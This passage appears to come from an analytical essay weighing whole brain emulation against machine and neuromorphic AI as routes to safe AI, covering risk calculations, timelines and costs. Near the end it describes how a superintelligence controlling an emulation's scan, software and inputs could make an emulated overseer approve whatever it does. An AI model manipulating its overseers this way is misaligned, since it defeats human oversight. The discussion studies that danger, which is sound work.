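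Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be more dangerous than either an AI designed from scratch or an accurate emulation. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, but it would lack the compassion that an accurate emulation inherits. Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve, falling as designs become more like the brain and then rising steeply as they approach accurate emulation. A research programme that stopped partway would therefore produce designs near the least safe point.

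*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research would probably advance AI before it produced an emulated person. Researchers could emulate parts of the brain long before a whole one, and AI companies could use those parts to build more capable systems. A project as large as whole brain emulation is unlikely to stay secret. Researchers could keep the most dangerous algorithms out of circulation by not emulating learning, but a mind that can't learn would be of little use. The essay puts the harmful stage at anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the way to a full emulation.

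Byrnes is more hopeful about connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. A wiring diagram of the cortex mainly shows what a brain has learned, so it would give AI developers only indirect clues about how the brain learns. A map would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Researchers who understood the circuits behind human kindness might be able to give an AI something similar. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* largely accepts the essay's warning but makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics.

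*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, makes a similar case. They note that the cubic millimetres of cortex mapped so far leave out the deeper structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers train language models partly on whether people approve of their answers, which shapes the models' behaviour but may not shape their internal drives. The two arguments are not fully independent, since Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's post. Both also depend on turning a map of human circuits into a drive that works in a very different kind of mind, which nobody has done.

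Eth would try to give emulation an advantage over neuromorphic AI by developing nanoscale probes that could observe synapses at work in a living brain. He thinks that, of the two, only emulation needs that much detail. But he also expects the probes to help neuroscience in general, which neuromorphic AI would draw on.

AI has so far advanced with little help from the brain. The essay against emulation research concedes this and attributes it to how little neuroscience has achieved. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That figure is rough, and it would be far too low if the money led to discovering how the cortex learns. But the faster ordinary AI improves, the less an algorithm copied from the brain would add.

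### Two transitions

Bostrom expects machine AI to eventually become more powerful than emulations. If he is right, emulating people first means going through two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulations and then to machine superintelligence.

Let a be the chance that emulation leads to catastrophe, b the chance that machine AI then does so in a world that has survived emulation, and c the chance of catastrophe if machine AI comes first. Emulation first is safer only if

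1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) < c

which is the same as

b < (c − a) / (1 − a)

If c is 0.3 and a is 0.1, b must be below 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Emulations would have to reduce the danger from machine AI by about a quarter just to offset the danger they added.

| Risk if machine AI comes first | Highest acceptable later risk, if emulation risk is 5% | If emulation risk is 10% | If emulation risk is 20% |
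|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | None | None |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 50% |

Someone who thinks machine AI has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster should accept a 10 percent risk from emulation for even a small improvement, but someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent should not accept that risk at all. *Superintelligence 27* likewise reports Bostrom's view that emulation is more attractive to people who are pessimistic about controlling AI.

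Emulations might reduce the later risk from machine AI. Bostrom suggests that a society of fast, numerous emulations would find machine AI less overwhelming than biological humans would, and that it is easier to control a mind only slightly cleverer than one's own. Whoever led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to build AI without close rivals. Eth adds that emulations could give a learning AI far more examples of human judgement, and that engineers could connect the AI directly to an emulated brain so that the AI carried out the emulation's wishes.

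Some of these benefits depend on speed. Eth relies on Hanson's thousandfold speedup, and the benefits would be much smaller at five times human speed. Many copies could make up some of the difference if the work were easy to divide among them.

The later risk could also rise. The emulation economy Hanson describes is more competitive than today's, and Eth worries that companies there might treat safeguards in AI as a luxury. A comment on Byrnes's post warns that emulated researchers might invent a dangerous AI before anyone had strong enough security to stop its release. If the main effect of emulations were to bring machine AI sooner, b could be higher than c, in which case developing emulation first would be worse even if the emulations were harmless.

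It is also unclear whether emulation would give people more time to react. Eth expects slow improvement because the brain is hard to redesign, while Grace expects a sudden jump once the copying is good enough. Both could be right, since the first working emulation might arrive suddenly and then improve slowly, especially if each emulation needed thousands of chips. Bostrom adds that a slow change would be easier to control but more likely to leave many rival powers.

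The calculation omits other dangers. If emulation delayed machine AI by long enough to add a 2 percent chance of some unrelated catastrophe, the limit on b in the main example would fall from 0.22 to about 0.21. A more important omission is that nobody can simply choose emulation. A push towards it might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.15, so the total risk with emulation first is 23.5 percent, compared with 30 percent for machine AI and 50 percent for neuromorphic AI:

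gain if the push produces emulation first: 30 − 23.5 = 6.5 points

loss if it produces neuromorphic AI first: 50 − 30 = 20 points

On these invented figures, the push reduces risk only if it is more than three times as likely to produce emulation as to produce neuromorphic AI. If it produces neither, ordinary machine AI still comes first and the risk is unchanged.

Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both transitions is unclear. Eth favours emulation if research can speed it up without also speeding up neuromorphic AI. Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, says it is "as unclear as ever" whether to pursue uploading. The disagreement is reasonable because no one has measured any of the probabilities.

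### Which is likely to come first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2017, Eth reported that common estimates of its arrival ranged across the whole 21st century. In 2026, djbinder expected it within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

If AGI took until late in the century, a human emulation in the 2040s would come first. But an AI well short of AGI could still be dangerous, or could do most of an emulation's work for less. Slow progress in AI would probably delay emulation too, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains.

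Byrnes describes one way that emulation could still arrive slightly before brain-like AI. He thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AI with less work. But if a complete map of a human brain had already been recorded when that understanding arrived, emulation might be possible at almost the same time. With secrecy and luck, emulations might then exist for a few years before brain-like AI did. Ordinary machine AI would also have to stay below human level throughout.

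djbinder thinks emulation would take at least about a year after AGI, even with superintelligent help. Much of the work is physical. Researchers may need to grow neurons for one to three months before they can measure how synapses change, then test the resulting model on a mouse, and only then scan a human brain. Preparing the tissue alone takes several weeks. djbinder puts the total at six months if almost everything works the first time, and more realistically at over a year.

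The scanning estimate assumes 16,000 microscopes running for a year. The arithmetic is right, but it combines a method of preparing tissue that has worked on tiny samples with microscopes that are 56 times faster but don't yet have high enough resolution. At the speed achieved on those samples, the scan would need about 900,000 microscopes. The appendix also gives 6.5 hours as the time to image a cubic millimetre of brain, but that is the time for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At the faster speed, each cubic millimetre would take about five days. This doesn't change the total, because the microscopes work in parallel.

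A year is therefore a reasonable lower limit but a poor central estimate. An emulation meant to guard against dangerous AI would also need long testing. Observing the emulation for two subjective years at five times human speed would take almost five months, and a serious fault would mean starting again. A superintelligence might find a much quicker method than slicing and imaging. djbinder doubts it, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from structures about 15 nanometres across. That is a strong argument against today's methods, but less so against methods nobody has thought of.

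### Emulations in a world with machine AI

If AGI came first, cheaper minds would already exist when emulations arrived. Having an emulation write a memo at $40,000 an hour might cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a language model can write the same memo for a few cents. djbinder estimates that the emulation would cost about a million times as much. Models that reason at length use many more tokens (the pieces of text they are billed for), but even a hundredfold increase would leave the emulation ten thousand times as expensive. Better hardware would make both cheaper.

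Few people would pay so much for ordinary work, so the case for emulations depends on tasks where people specifically want a trusted human. djbinder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than a machine AI, because developers can inspect a language model's internal state and will have put much more effort into testing it. A slightly inaccurate emulation might also be "effectively drunk or insane".

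Inspection gives machine AI little advantage, because researchers could also record every neuron of an emulation, and they understand only parts of what either kind of network does. They would probably learn more from psychological tests of an unaltered emulation than from tests of a language model. Doctors and psychologists designed the tests for human minds, and a model trained on human writing may pass them by imitation. Greater experience with machine AI is a real advantage, since developers would have watched it at work for years before anyone ran the first human emulation.

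Language models also weaken the case for emulations as a record of human values. djbinder notes that the models already contain a detailed picture of moral reasoning, and that researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. But a system can describe values without sharing them. Researchers could give an emulated person the same dilemma a thousand times, worded differently each time and with no memory of the earlier versions. That could show which of the person's judgements were stable, but a fair picture of human values would require emulating many people.

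djbinder sees the most promise in a world that has halted further AI development and needs time. Even there, the memo finds little value in paying for emulation research now. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and early spending saves Δ months. The spending matters only if the halt would have collapsed in the months saved, which has a probability of roughly

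h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, and then equals Δ/(eT). With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it is about 0.9 percent, and djbinder uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. The memo multiplies this by a 1 percent chance that the world agrees to a halt in which emulations are useful, and by a 10-point reduction in catastrophic risk if they arrive in time:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

Spending $100 million would thus reduce the risk by three in a million. Each of these inputs is a guess, and putting the chance of the halt at 10 percent would make the result ten times as large.

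The 12-month figure also depends on AGI helping to build the emulations during the halt. Governments that feared AGI enough to stop its development might not allow that. If the work took ten years without such help, and early research shortened it by one year, the largest possible benefit would be nearly 4 percent instead of 0.9 percent. Research done now would matter more under a strict halt than the memo suggests, but the halt would also have to last much longer.

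Emulations would also make a halt to AI development harder to enforce. Each would need thousands of AI chips, and inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre was running an emulation rather than training a new AI. Byrnes hopes that emulations could take over work that machine AI would otherwise do, which would make a ban easier to accept. They would first have to become much cheaper.

Schons says in his Asimov Press essay that he took up the subject mainly to limit the harm from advanced AI. He hoped that thoughts and behaviour taken from human brains would help to align it. He is now less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly, and he puts more emphasis on scientific and medical uses. His doubt carries some weight because it goes against his professional interest in the field's importance.

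An existing superintelligence could probably build emulations faster and run them more cheaply than people could, but those emulations would be poor overseers of it. If the superintelligence controlled the scan, the software and everything an emulation saw, it could produce an emulated person who sincerely approved of whatever it did. An emulation's approval would be more trustworthy if people had built the emulation with weaker AI tools, checked each stage themselves and kept the superintelligence away from the emulation's hardware.

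If the superintelligence were already safe, emulation could still matter to people who were dying or wanted to live much longer. Fast emulations could also keep up with decisions that AIs made too quickly for biological people to follow, and take part in long debates about how humanity should use its new powers. djbinder's memo excludes these later uses, so its low estimate of how much emulations could improve safety doesn't apply to them.
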